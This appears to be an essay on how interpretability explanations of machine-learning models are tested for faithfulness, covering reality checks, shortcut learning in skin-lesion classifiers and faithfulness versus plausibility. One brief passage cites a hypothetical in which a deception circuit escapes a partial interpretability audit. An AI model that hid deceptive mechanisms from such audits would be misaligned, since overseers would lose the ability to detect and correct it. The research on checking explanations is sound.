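# The reality check for interpretation techniques: what it means for an explanation to capture a model faithfully

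## What interpretation techniques claim and why the claims need checking

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine-learning model has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Its tools, called interpretation techniques, take a trained model and return a claim about it, known as an explanation. An explanation might be that a prediction depended mostly on two words in a sentence. Explanations can be wrong, and a wrong one may look just like a right one, so researchers have also had to develop ways to test them. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) call these tests reality checks in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*.

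### Models and their explanations

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the function on one example after another, compares each output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the entries in a patient's record, are called features. Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. Each layer computes intermediate numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

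No programmer writes down the method a trained network uses to solve its task. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research summary about the company's language model Claude, describes the model's strategies as encoded in billions of computations for every word, and as "inscrutable to us". Researchers use interpretation techniques to try to recover some of that method after training. The resulting explanations mostly take one of three forms.

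A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a network that rates the phrase "not very good" as negative. Their technique scores groups of words as well as single words, so it can show that "very good" pushes the rating strongly towards positive and that adding "not" reverses the effect. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture.

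A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the standard small example, in which a language model continues repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a small network, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) do this together. One head copies information about each item into the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. At the second B, the other head uses that information to attend to C, and the network predicts C.

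Explanations may also come in words, such as the label "responds to doctors" for a single neuron, an example from *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026). But individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now often label the output of a sparse autoencoder instead. This second network learns to rewrite the model's activations as combinations of a few candidate features from a very large stock. Researchers hope that each candidate stands for one recognisable concept. Language models also produce verbal explanations themselves. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and readers may be tempted to treat it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

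### "Some notion of reality"

Singh and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model. They take "knowledge" to imply that the information is correct, so they use the term "interpretation" on the assumption that the technique behind it has passed "some form of reality check", meaning that it "faithfully captures some notion of reality".

The word "some" in both phrases leaves open which check the technique must pass and which reality it is checked against. The definition that Singh and colleagues adopt covers relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model", and these can differ. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives an example from earlier medical work, in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The explanation "asthma lowers the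 predicted risk" was right about the model. But asthma patients died less often only because they received more aggressive treatment, so the explanation would have been dangerously wrong as a statement about the disease.

Changing the asthma entry in a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk changes would test whether the explanation describes the model correctly, but no number of such tests would reveal anything about the treatment. A doctor could equally make the opposite error by attributing a low score to the patient's youth, which would be medically sound, when the model had relied on the asthma entry.

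Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model's own computation, and faithfulness to the phenomenon is how accurately it describes the process in the world that produced the data, here the course of pneumonia. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) similarly distinguishes interpretations that go wrong because the model fits the data badly from those that go wrong because they fit the model badly. Singh and colleagues call tests of both kinds "reality checks", from predictive accuracy to agreement with what cosmologists already know. Learning that an explanation passed a reality check is therefore not very informative until one knows whether the check compared it with the model or with the world.

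### The argument for checking

Singh and colleagues mention concerns about how people use interpretation techniques, but they do not spell out the argument for checking the explanations these techniques produce. That argument has four premises: an explanation is a claim that can be false, nobody can simply read the model's computation and compare it with the explanation, a false explanation can look as good as a true one, and people act on explanations. If all four hold, anyone who relies on an unchecked explanation may well be relying on a false one, with no sign that it is false.

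Some of what interpretation techniques produce is not yet a claim that could be true or false. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a heatmap that highlights the ears in a picture of a cat. A reader would naturally conclude that the ears matter most to the network. This could mean that blurring the ears would lower the score for "cat", that some part of the network specialises in ears, or merely that the score is sensitive to small changes there. Someone has to choose one of these meanings before the conclusion can be tested.

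Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a hypothesis testable by improving a bad one in steps. They begin with the statement that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of a network's function, which no experiment could refute because "foundation" is undefined. They end with a prediction that silencing neurons selective for, say, curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They compare this with a rival hypothesis that the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, in which case silencing such a pattern should do more damage than silencing single neurons. An explanation this specific can be tested, but a picture alone must first be turned into a claim.

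Some models are simple enough for a person to follow their computation directly. Lipton's strictest notion of transparency requires that a person could take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A decision tree with five questions meets this standard, so a person can check an explanation of it against the tree itself. Lipton argues that size matters more here than the type of model, because nobody can follow a linear model with enough features or a deep enough tree. Even in a simple model, a single weight can mislead. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

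Barez and colleagues note that researchers can readily observe and alter a neural network's internal states, unlike those of a brain. But researchers can see all of these numbers without understanding how the network works. Studying its outputs isn't enough either, because two models can behave identically while relying on very different mechanisms, as Lee and colleagues stress. Researchers routinely test predictions by holding back part of the data and comparing the predictions with the known answers, but an explanation of a real network usually has no known answer to compare it with. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* observes that the validation of interpretations has received surprisingly little attention.

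Researchers can check an explanation of a model even if nobody has the whole true account of how the model works. An explanation has consequences for how the network should behave, and researchers can test these one at a time because they can change any activation and rerun the network.

Leavitt and Morcos argue that an evocative graphic can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the model. For example, many techniques compute heatmaps from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, and these methods naturally emphasise edges. People also find edges striking, so a heatmap that traces the outline of a cat will please viewers for reasons that may have nothing to do with the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers cases from several families of techniques, including sparse autoencoders and circuit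 discovery, in which researchers obtained plausible-looking explanations from networks that had random weights and had learned nothing.

A familiar explanation can mislead in the same way. According to TechSpot's report on Anthropic's research, when Claude adds 36 and 59, one part of the model approximates the total while another works on the final digits. Most people would instead guess that it uses the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one, which also fits every correct sum.

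Both false and faithful explanations can look wrong. A heatmap that lit up an empty corner of the picture would raise suspicion, but the suspicion might be unwarranted. Lee and colleagues recall models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which could often answer correctly when shown only one of the two sentences. A faithful explanation of such a model would look wrong because the model ignores half of the problem. An explanation's appearance is therefore poor evidence for or against its faithfulness, and showing more attractive examples does not improve that evidence. *Position* (2026), which criticises the evaluation of explanations in genomics, points out that the customary one to five "successful" examples give no information about the typical quality of a technique's explanations.

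Singh and colleagues list medicine, policy-making and science among the uses of explanations, along with auditing models for fairness or for regulators. Lipton discusses European proposals to give people affected by an automated decision a right to an explanation, but leaves open how anyone could show that such an explanation is "correct and not merely appeasing". Barez and colleagues worry about false confidence in safety work. In their hypothetical case, a team examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and declares that there is none, but the circuit is in the other 70%.

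The stakes are sometimes lower, and how demanding a check should be depends on how the explanation will be used. If a biologist treats an explanation as a hint about what to test next, a wrong one loses them some time, and the follow-up experiment is the check, provided someone runs it. Leavitt and Morcos also accept intuition as a starting point.

One objection to the whole argument, which draws on points Lipton makes, is that perhaps an explanation that helps its user needs no further check. A diagnostic model might help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, without shedding any light on how it reached its diagnosis. The explanations people give for their own decisions also convey useful information, though they seem unlikely to describe what happened in their brains. If doctors decide better with an explanation than without it, an objector will ask what is gained by finding out whether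 it also describes the model's computation. This is a serious challenge to using faithfulness as the test, and none of the four premises addresses it.

### What makes a test a check

A test helps show whether an explanation is true only if a false explanation could fail it. Leavitt and Morcos give an example of a prediction that is very unlikely to fail, which is that if selectivity for features is important, we should find selective neurons. Somebody who looks for selective neurons in a large network will probably find a few, whether or not they are important.

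More often, a claim runs no risk of failing because researchers decide what counts as success after seeing the results. To prevent this, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, sets its numerical thresholds before the analysis. A claim that misses its threshold has failed, and researchers cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one that passes. Without such thresholds, the paper argues, a sceptical reader cannot tell a researcher who has identified a mechanism from one who has fitted a story to noise. *Position* argues that genomics researchers should likewise choose their measure before examining the explanations, then report it for all test samples. One such measure is how much an explanation overlaps with DNA sites that biologists have already annotated. This tests the explanation against biology, and *Position* also calls for tests of whether it is faithful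 to the model.

The other condition is that the explanation must not itself produce the result of the test. This is easiest to see with arithmetic. The technique behind the "not very good" example, contextual decomposition, splits the network's output score g(x) into a part β(x) that it credits to the chosen words and a part γ(x) for everything else, so that

β(x) + γ(x) = g(x).

Contextual decomposition carries the split between the chosen words and the rest of the input through the network layer by layer. Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose the chosen words contribute 3 to such a unit and the rest of the input contributes −2. The unit receives 1 and passes on 1. Contextual decomposition assigns 3 to the words and −2 to the rest. A different rule could first assign the rest what it would produce alone, which is 0, and then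 assign the remaining 1 to the words. Both splits add up to 1, so checking the total can't show which rule better describes the network.

Other failures of independence are harder to spot. One check in Singh and colleagues' chapter is whether the highest-scoring phrases make sense, with "great fun" coming out as positive and "bleak and desperate" as negative. This check would catch a technique that returned gibberish, but a technique that ignored the network and looked the words up in a list of positive and negative words would also pass. More generally, as Leavitt and Morcos argue, researchers have to be able to tell whether a result is due to the method or to the system under study.

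The neuron labelled "responds to doctors" illustrates both conditions. Lee and colleagues imagine it in a model that translates English into Spanish, where it triggers the masculine article "el". In their toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. If the label is right, the model infers gender from profession, a bias that should be fixed. But "responds to men" fits the same data equally well, and on that reading the neuron merely passes on the gender of the person in the sentence. More sentences of the same kind can't distinguish the two labels, but a sentence about a woman who is a doctor can. The neuron should be active if the first label is right and inactive if the second is, so running the model on that sentence will rule out one of them.

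## Two kinds of accuracy: the model about the world, the explanation about the model

Running the translation model on a sentence about a female doctor would show what its neuron responds to, but not whether the model is right to treat doctors as men. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) give these two questions separate names in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*. Singh, Ha and Yu adopted that framework in their 2021 chapter and reported a series of checks that test quite different things.

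### Where the errors arise

Murdoch and colleagues divide the work into fitting a model to data about a phenomenon and then applying an interpretation technique to the fitted model. Predictive accuracy measures how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy, their name for faithfulness, is how well the explanation reflects what the model has learned.

Their third criterion is relevancy. An explanation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem they have chosen. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may want different explanations of the same genomic model, though the explanations should be consistent with one another. The purpose also determines which kind of accuracy matters more. Someone auditing a model for racial discrimination mainly needs descriptive accuracy, because the audit is about the model.

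Researchers usually estimate predictive accuracy on held-out test data. Murdoch and colleagues say that this data must resemble the population of interest, since a model that works on one hospital's patients may fail on another's. They also warn that a good average can hide a class of cases on which the model does badly, and that nobody should trust explanations of a model that changes dramatically when retrained on slightly less data.

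Descriptive accuracy is much harder to measure without known answers. Researchers usually fall back on a few hand-picked explanations that look "reasonable", an approach Murdoch and colleagues call unfalsifiable.

One way around the problem is to fit a model that people can read. Murdoch and colleagues describe a list of seven if–then rules, learned from the records of 12,586 patients, that predicts who will have a stroke within a year of a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). The rules are the model, so explaining it adds no error. They may still predict strokes inaccurately, and rules of this kind can change considerably when researchers retrain the model. For images and other complex data, readable models often predict poorly, so researchers tend to train a network and explain it afterwards.

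An explanation may still be useful if either accuracy is low, but Murdoch and colleagues consider it especially important then to validate it externally, for example with a further experiment. The choice of experiment depends on whether the error is in the model or in the explanation, as a classifier of skin lesions shows.

### One classifier, four cases

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration maintains a large public archive of skin lesion photographs, which researchers use to train networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Many of the photographs also show a coloured patch, a chart for calibrating colours. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) downloaded a set of these images for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. In that set, 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) contain a patch, and none of the 2,506 malignant images does. A program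 that answered "benign" whenever it found a patch would be right about all of those images, which make up 41% of the set, without examining a single lesion.

If researchers split the collection at random into training and test images, the test images contain the same pattern, so the same shortcut works on them. But in a clinic, a doctor might well photograph a malignant lesion next to a chart. The network can therefore do well on the archive's test images and still have poor predictive accuracy for patients in the clinic. The table takes the clinic as the population of interest. For simplicity, it assumes that the network relies on either the lesion or the patch, and that someone explains the network with a heatmap.

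| | Heatmap is right about the network | Heatmap is wrong about the network |
|---|---|---|
| **Network relies on the lesion** | It marks the lesion. | It marks the patch, and a sound network looks broken. |
| **Network relies on the patch** | It marks the patch, which reveals the fault. | It marks the lesion, and a faulty network looks sound. |

When the network is accurate about the world and the heatmap is accurate about the network, a reader can learn from the heatmap about both skin cancer and the network. If the network relies on the patch and the heatmap marks it, the heatmap is very useful for diagnosing the network, but worthless for learning about skin cancer. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) show heatmaps of this kind in *Interpretations are Useful* and then retrain the network. A doctor who judged such a heatmap by whether it made medical sense would reject it, even though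 it correctly showed what the network relied on. If instead the network relies on the lesion and the heatmap marks the patch, researchers may waste time trying to fix a network that isn't broken.

The hard case is when both steps fail and the errors cancel. Suppose the network classifies a lesion as benign because of the patch, but the heatmap highlights the lesion's regular border, perhaps because the technique favours edges. A dermatologist approves, since regular borders are typical of benign lesions. The explanation is true of skin cancer but false of the network. Checking biopsy results wouldn't expose the error either. They could confirm that lesions with regular borders are mostly benign, and the network would still miss cancers that a doctor had photographed next to a chart.

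An error in the model and an error in the explanation don't have to cancel. The heatmap could mark a stray hair that the network didn't use and that has nothing to do with the disease, but somebody would probably notice that mistake.

An experiment on the network can expose the hard case. Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network on the archive and then altered the test images. In benign images with a patch, they used a second network to paint artificial skin over the patch, and they measured how far the classifier's output moved:

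average change = (1/n) Σ | P(benign, patch removed) − P(benign, original image) |

where the sum runs over the n benign test images that contain a patch. If the patch had no influence, this number would be close to zero. They also pasted patches into malignant images. After setting aside the images in which the patch covered part of the lesion, they had 361 of the 492 malignant test images left.

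They found that the classifier based its "benign" predictions partly on the patches, and that inserting patches into malignant images significantly increased misdiagnoses. Painting over part of an image might change a prediction for reasons unrelated to the patch, so they also painted artificial skin over random areas of images that had no patch and compared the predictions. These experiments did not require a heatmap, so their results can be used to check one. A heatmap that gave the patch no importance would be wrong about this classifier, regardless of what a dermatologist thought of it.

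### Prediction as a reality check

Singh and colleagues write in the 2021 chapter that predictive accuracy can be seen as "the most common form of reality check". The idea comes from Yu's wider work on data analysis. In *Veridical Data Science*, Yu and Kumbier (2019) ask why mathematical conclusions should describe a reality that exists independently of mathematics. Their answer relies on prediction, because researchers can reject or update a model that fails to predict new observations. A footnote allows for other reality checks, such as whether a model recovers known phenomena.

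Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, explain that the PCS framework's first principle is called "predictability" rather than "reality" because early work dealt only with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. The principle now also covers comparisons with expert knowledge and tests of whether a pattern found in one part of the data reappears in another.

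Prediction is an excellent check on a model, but it does not test an explanation of the model. Suppose two techniques explain the same skin-lesion classifier, and one heatmap marks the lesion while the other marks the patch. The classifier's predictive accuracy is the same either way, so it can't be used to choose between the heatmaps. The 2019 framework implies this. Murdoch and colleagues point out that predictive accuracy is fixed after training, so a researcher explaining a finished model has only descriptive accuracy and relevancy to consider.

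A model's predictive accuracy matters when we use the model to draw conclusions about the world, because we are unlikely to learn much about the data from a model that fits them badly. Accuracy doesn't matter if the question is only how the model works, since an explanation can faithfully describe a model that predicts badly.

The exception is an explanation that itself makes predictions. The seven stroke rules are one example, and the chapter has a more complicated one from cell biology. Cells take in material through small pits coated with a protein called clathrin. Some pits succeed and others abort, and a second protein, auxilin, arrives only at those that succeed. Researchers had trained a network to predict the auxilin signal from a recording of the clathrin signal over time. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021) replaces this network with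 a much simpler model built on a wavelet, a short wave-shaped template that a program matches against the recording at several scales.

An algorithm adjusts the wavelet's shape so that the original network's importance scores fall on as few wavelet measurements as possible, while keeping it a valid wavelet from which the recording can be reconstructed. Singh and colleagues then keep the six largest measurements at each of five scales and feed these 30 numbers into a linear model. They report an R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, of 0.262 for the distilled model, 0.237 for the original network and 0.197 for a standard wavelet.

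This is good evidence that the readable distilled model captures something true about cells, but much weaker evidence that it describes the original network. A perfect description of the network would make the same predictions and have the same R², so the improvement shows that the two models differ. Comparing their outputs on each recording would show how closely they agree. An R² of 0.262 also leaves nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, so the advice about external validation applies here. The authors begin this validation by pointing out that the learned wavelet picks up a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, which fits the assembly and rapid breakdown of a pit.

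When the researchers trained the wavelet without the importance scores, R² fell to 0.231. The scores therefore seem to carry useful information from the network, but any similar constraint might also have helped. Ruling that out would require a run with scrambled scores.

### Training against an explanation

Two other experiments in the chapter use explanations to change a network. Rieger and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

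total error = prediction error + λ × explanation error

The explanation error is the difference between the importance scores that contextual decomposition assigns and the scores the user wants, and λ sets its weight. To discourage a network from using patches, for example, the user sets the desired score for every patch to zero.

Their first test uses ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which every digit has its own colour. In the test images the colours are inverted. An ordinary network gets only 0.2% of these images right. Guessing would get 10%, so the result shows that the network relies on colour rather than merely failing to recognise the digits. Rieger and colleagues then penalise the scores of single pixels, which can show colour but not shape, and accuracy rises to 31.0%. The same approach with two rival techniques reaches 0.2% and 10.0%, the latter only because the network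 gives the same answer for every image.

Here predictive accuracy does provide some evidence about explanations. Reducing the scores shifted the network from colour towards shape, which would be unlikely if the scores had nothing to do with how the network used single pixels. Accuracy also rose as the penalty increased. However, the evidence is indirect, and 31% is far below the 97.7% that a standard network achieves on ordinary digits. The advantage over the rivals also depends on the task. In a variant where the misleading signal is a grey patch in a corner of the image, all three penalties raise accuracy from about 60% to between 97% and 99%. Singh and colleagues are suitably cautious in titling their account of the colour experiment "Towards reality check".

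The other experiment applies the penalty to the patches in the skin-lesion images. Rieger and colleagues report AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one, and F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the network finds most of the malignant lesions with few false alarms. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | F1, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
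|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Penalty on patches | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The 2021 chapter gives higher figures for the same comparison, with the AUC on images without patches rising from 0.93 to 0.95 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.73. But it leaves out the middle row, which shows that simply discarding the patched images achieves about half of the improvement.

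It also shows that these scores reveal little about the shortcut. The ordinary network does better on the full set of test images than on those without patches, but so does the network that never saw a patch during training, by almost the same margin. The difference does not establish that the ordinary network relies on patches, because the patched images may just be easier to classify. Nauta and colleagues found that reliance by changing the images, and nobody could have inferred it from these averages.

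Training against an explanation also makes that explanation less useful as a check afterwards. The penalty pushes down the scores on the patches, so we should expect low scores whether or not the network has stopped using them. In the worst case, the penalty could make a faulty network look sound. Rieger and colleagues partly address this by examining the retrained network with a different heatmap technique, which also assigns less importance to the patches. Pasting patches into malignant images and running them through the retrained network would be a more direct test.

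### Agreement with what people know

Several of the chapter's checks compare explanations with human knowledge. The simplest examines the highest-scoring phrases, and a technique could pass it by looking words up in a list. In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) scored phrases throughout a set of film reviews and averaged each phrase's score over all its occurrences. They report that the top phrases "are all indeed positive/negative". One of the most negative single words is "sleep", which is not usually a negative word but makes sense as one in a film review. The reader supplies that context, and a willing reader can find a context that justifies the scores of many other words. The check compares the explanations with English usage and only indirectly with the network.

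The gravity of matter bends light from distant galaxies, and astronomers can use the resulting distortions to map where the matter is. In *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020) trained a network to estimate the total density of matter in the universe from such maps. They used 100,000 maps from computer simulations of ten universes with different properties, and the network achieved an R² of 0.92 on 10,000 test maps. Because the maps are simulated, the network might have learned to recognise quirks of the simulation program. Test maps with the same quirks would not reveal this, just as test images with patches do not reveal the skin classifier's shortcut.

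Scores for single pixels would mean little to a cosmologist, so the researchers score patterns of different sizes instead. If T is the mathematical transformation that rewrites a map x as a sum of waves s, then the network f, which takes maps, can be turned into a function that takes waves:

f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s))

The new function converts the waves back into a map and runs the original network on it. Any attribution technique can then score the waves. Here, contextual decomposition gave the highest scores to patterns roughly the size of galaxy clusters, which are known to be very sensitive to the density of matter. The scores fell at finer scales, where the simulations become unreliable.

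That is encouraging, but the check tests the network and the technique together. If the scores had peaked at the finest scales, nobody could have told whether the network had learned a quirk or the technique had misdescribed the network. Errors in the two could also cancel out and produce the same agreement. The researchers say only that the result "seems to correspond" to known cosmology.

Rewolinski and Yu suggest making expert judgment stricter by showing experts fake results alongside the real ones and checking whether they can tell that the real findings make sense. This gives the result a chance to fail and guards against experts who can find a story for any picture. But it still tests the result against the experts' beliefs about the world. In the hard case of the skin classifier, a dermatologist shown a heatmap marking the lesion and a "fake" marking the patch would choose the lesion,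 even though the fake would be the faithful explanation.

The chapter also reports a study by Singh and colleagues of whether explanations help people choose the better of two networks. The participants were eleven graduate students who had taken a class in machine learning. The researchers made the worse network by shuffling some of the weights of a working one, which reduced its accuracy on film reviews, for example, from 85.8% to 79.8%. The students saw explanations of both networks on two examples, one that only the original network had classified correctly and one that only the damaged network had, so they couldn't identify the better network from the predictions alone. The students repeated the task for four explanation techniques on three datasets.

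On film reviews, the students did better than chance only with contextual decomposition and its hierarchical version, which groups words or image regions step by step into larger units. On handwritten digits, the hierarchical version was no better than the other techniques. On photographs, the students beat chance only with the hierarchical version, but its differences from the other techniques were not statistically significant (p-values from 0.07 to 0.15), which the 2021 chapter omits. Each student answered three questions per technique and dataset, so each percentage is based on 33 answers. The study measures relevancy, or whether an explanation helps its audience with a task. It is poor evidence of descriptive accuracy, because people can also do well with an unfaithful explanation.

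### Why simulation counts as a weaker check

The remaining experiment is the only one in the chapter where the researchers decided the correct answer in advance. Singh and colleagues generated inputs made of random numbers, chose one frequency at random and labelled each input by whether that frequency was above or below its median strength. They trained a network to predict the label and checked whether each technique gave the chosen frequency the highest score. Over 500 simulated datasets, contextual decomposition failed 2 times (0.4%), while three rival techniques each failed 18 to 21 times (3.6% to 4.2%). This is a clear advantage for contextual decomposition, but the differences among the rivals are too small to mean much.

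Singh and colleagues nevertheless say in the chapter that a simulation is not in general a reality check, and that it counts as a "weaker form" of one only if it captures reality well. Their reason is that the planted answer describes invented data. A technique might find one frequency in random noise and still fail on a network trained on photographs. *Designing a Data Science simulation with MERITS* (2024), a guide based on the same framework, therefore lists realism as a quality of a good simulation. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that well-vetted simulations based on real data can stand in for a reality check in some clinical settings.

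Whether simulation is the weaker check depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about skin cancer or the universe, predicting real observations is clearly better evidence than success on invented data. For a claim about how a network works, simulation seems to me the better check, because we can at least use it to distinguish a good explanation from a bad one, which we can't do with the network's predictive accuracy.

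In the simulation, the researchers know which frequency determines the label, but they still have to infer what the network learned. Murdoch and colleagues argue that a network that predicts new cases almost perfectly has probably recovered some aspects of the process that generated the data. This inference works well for the planted frequency, because no other frequency carries information about the label. It would fail for the training images in ColorMNIST, where a network could predict almost perfectly from either colour or shape. Independent frequencies make the inference safe but also make the data unlike photographs of skin, in which a patch and a benign lesion often appear together.

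## Faithful, convincing and useful explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the model, plausibility is how convincing people find it, and usefulness is how much it helps them with a task. These distinctions are needed to answer doctors who may see no point in asking whether an explanation is true of the model if it improves their decisions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated faithfulness from plausibility for systems that process language. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, treats all three as separate dimensions of quality.

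*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives two extreme cases. A complete copy of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful as an explanation but would convince nobody. Someone could also ask the intended readers which words they themselves would rely on, and present their answer as an explanation of the model. The readers would find it very convincing, although it would have nothing to do with the model.

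Milder versions of the second case occur in practice. Some systems learn to explain a model's decisions in sentences by imitating human-written explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this makes the sentences plausible but does not guarantee that they are faithful. Measurements also suggest that more plausible explanations are not reliably more faithful. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) compared its human-aligned scores for image explanations with a measure of faithfulness and found a "rather weak correlation". Sun found a trade-off between one measure of faithfulness and agreement with human annotators, particularly for explanations that link pairs of phrases.

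### A helpful explanation that is false

Usefulness is also a poor guide to faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented system. It highlights the parts of a text that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. When the model is right, the system highlights random words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task. On yes-or-no questions, they could answer every question correctly by reversing the model's answer whenever punctuation was highlighted. But because the system picks the words and punctuation marks at random, people learn nothing from them about what the model relied on.

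A real system could not do this so neatly, because it would have to detect when the model was wrong. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users. For example, a technique might produce tidier heatmaps when the model is confident, which might also be when the model is more often right. Users would then benefit from the tidiness even if the heatmaps marked the wrong pixels.

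The doctors are therefore partly right. If they only want to know when to trust the model, the invented system works, and a trial with doctors is the right way to test it. But a green or red light would work equally well. The highlighted words add nothing, and anyone who acts on them will be misled. An engineer might retrain the model to ignore a word it had never used, or a defendant might contest a risk score on grounds that played no part in it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and believes the explanation shows how the model reached it.

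A helpful explanation needs to be checked for faithfulness only if someone uses it as information about the model. A tool that only shows a doctor similar past cases can't be unfaithful, because it isn't presented as a description of the model. But anyone who wants to repair, audit or contest the model needs evidence that the explanation is faithful, not just that it helped people with some other task.

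### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers can't directly compare an explanation with a model's reasoning, so they test something they can observe and have to assume it is connected to that reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three such assumptions behind existing tests, without endorsing them.

One assumption used to test faithfulness is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. An interpretation technique would then be unfaithful if it gave different explanations for two models that always agree. Lyu and colleagues reject this test, using sorting programs as a counterexample. One program might sort a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest number left, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. The two programs return identical results for every list, but faithful accounts of their steps should differ.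 The test still makes sense for explanations that cover only how the output depends on the input. Replacing a 3 in the list with a 7 changes the result in the same way in both programs, so the explanation of that change should also be the same.

The same assumption also supports a more direct test, for explanations that can make predictions themselves. If the explanation of a network is a short list of rules, researchers can run the rules and the network on the same n inputs and count how often they agree:

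fidelity = (number of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same output) / n

Fidelity differs from predictive accuracy because it compares the rules with the network's outputs instead of the correct answers. Rules with perfect fidelity would reproduce all the network's mistakes.

Most explanations can't be run in this way, but a person can sometimes stand in for the missing program. In forward simulation, people see an input and its explanation, without access to the model, and try to predict the model's output. Researchers often measure faithfulness by how much better these people do than people who see only the input. Lyu and colleagues consider this sensible but warn that it can mislead in several ways. People may not understand a faithful explanation, or may give the answer they think is correct instead of predicting the model's answer. An explanation can also leak the output.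 If the model's task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, an explanation containing the word "not" probably accompanies the answer "contradiction". In the extreme case, the explanation is just the answer, which makes prediction trivial and explains nothing. One remedy is to replace the people with a second model that sees explanations while it learns to imitate the original, but not when it is tested on new inputs.

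Even perfect fidelity would not show that an explanation describes the model's computation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to account for them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin does not claim to know what COMPAS computes, only that this can't be determined from ProPublica's model. Low fidelity is good evidence against a set of rules meant to describe the whole model, but high fidelity is much weaker evidence that the model works as the rules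 suggest.

Another group of tests rests on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers change an input slightly, confirm that the output barely changes, and check that the explanation barely changes too. One version adds the same constant to all the inputs. Lyu and colleagues object that a model may well reason differently about similar inputs. For example, it might be equally confident about two pictures of cats that differ only in fur length, but recognise one cat by its body shape and the other by its ears. A faithful technique should then give different explanations. The test is also hard to apply to text, because changing a word is never as slight as a small change in a pixel's brightness. Lyu and colleagues still see some value in stable explanations, because people find them easier to understand.

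The last assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. This justifies deleting the highest-scoring words and expecting the prediction to change. But parts of an input often work together. Suppose a model rates a film review as negative if it contains either "awful" or "terrible", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the rating, so a test that deletes one word at a time would suggest that neither matters. A sentence with missing words may also be unlike anything the model saw in training, and the prediction might change for that reason alone.

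### What experts can and cannot judge

Jacovi and Goldberg also propose that human judgements of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness. People don't know how the model reached its output, and if they did, they wouldn't need the explanation. They also exclude gold labels, the correct answers that people supply. A technique should explain the model's mistakes as faithfully as its successes, but a test built around the correct answers favours explanations of what the model should have done.

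Lyu and colleagues imagine an explanation indicating that a model judges film reviews mainly by words such as "the" and "a". Annotators who had marked "awesome" as the important word would give this explanation a low score, even if the model did rely on "the" and "a".

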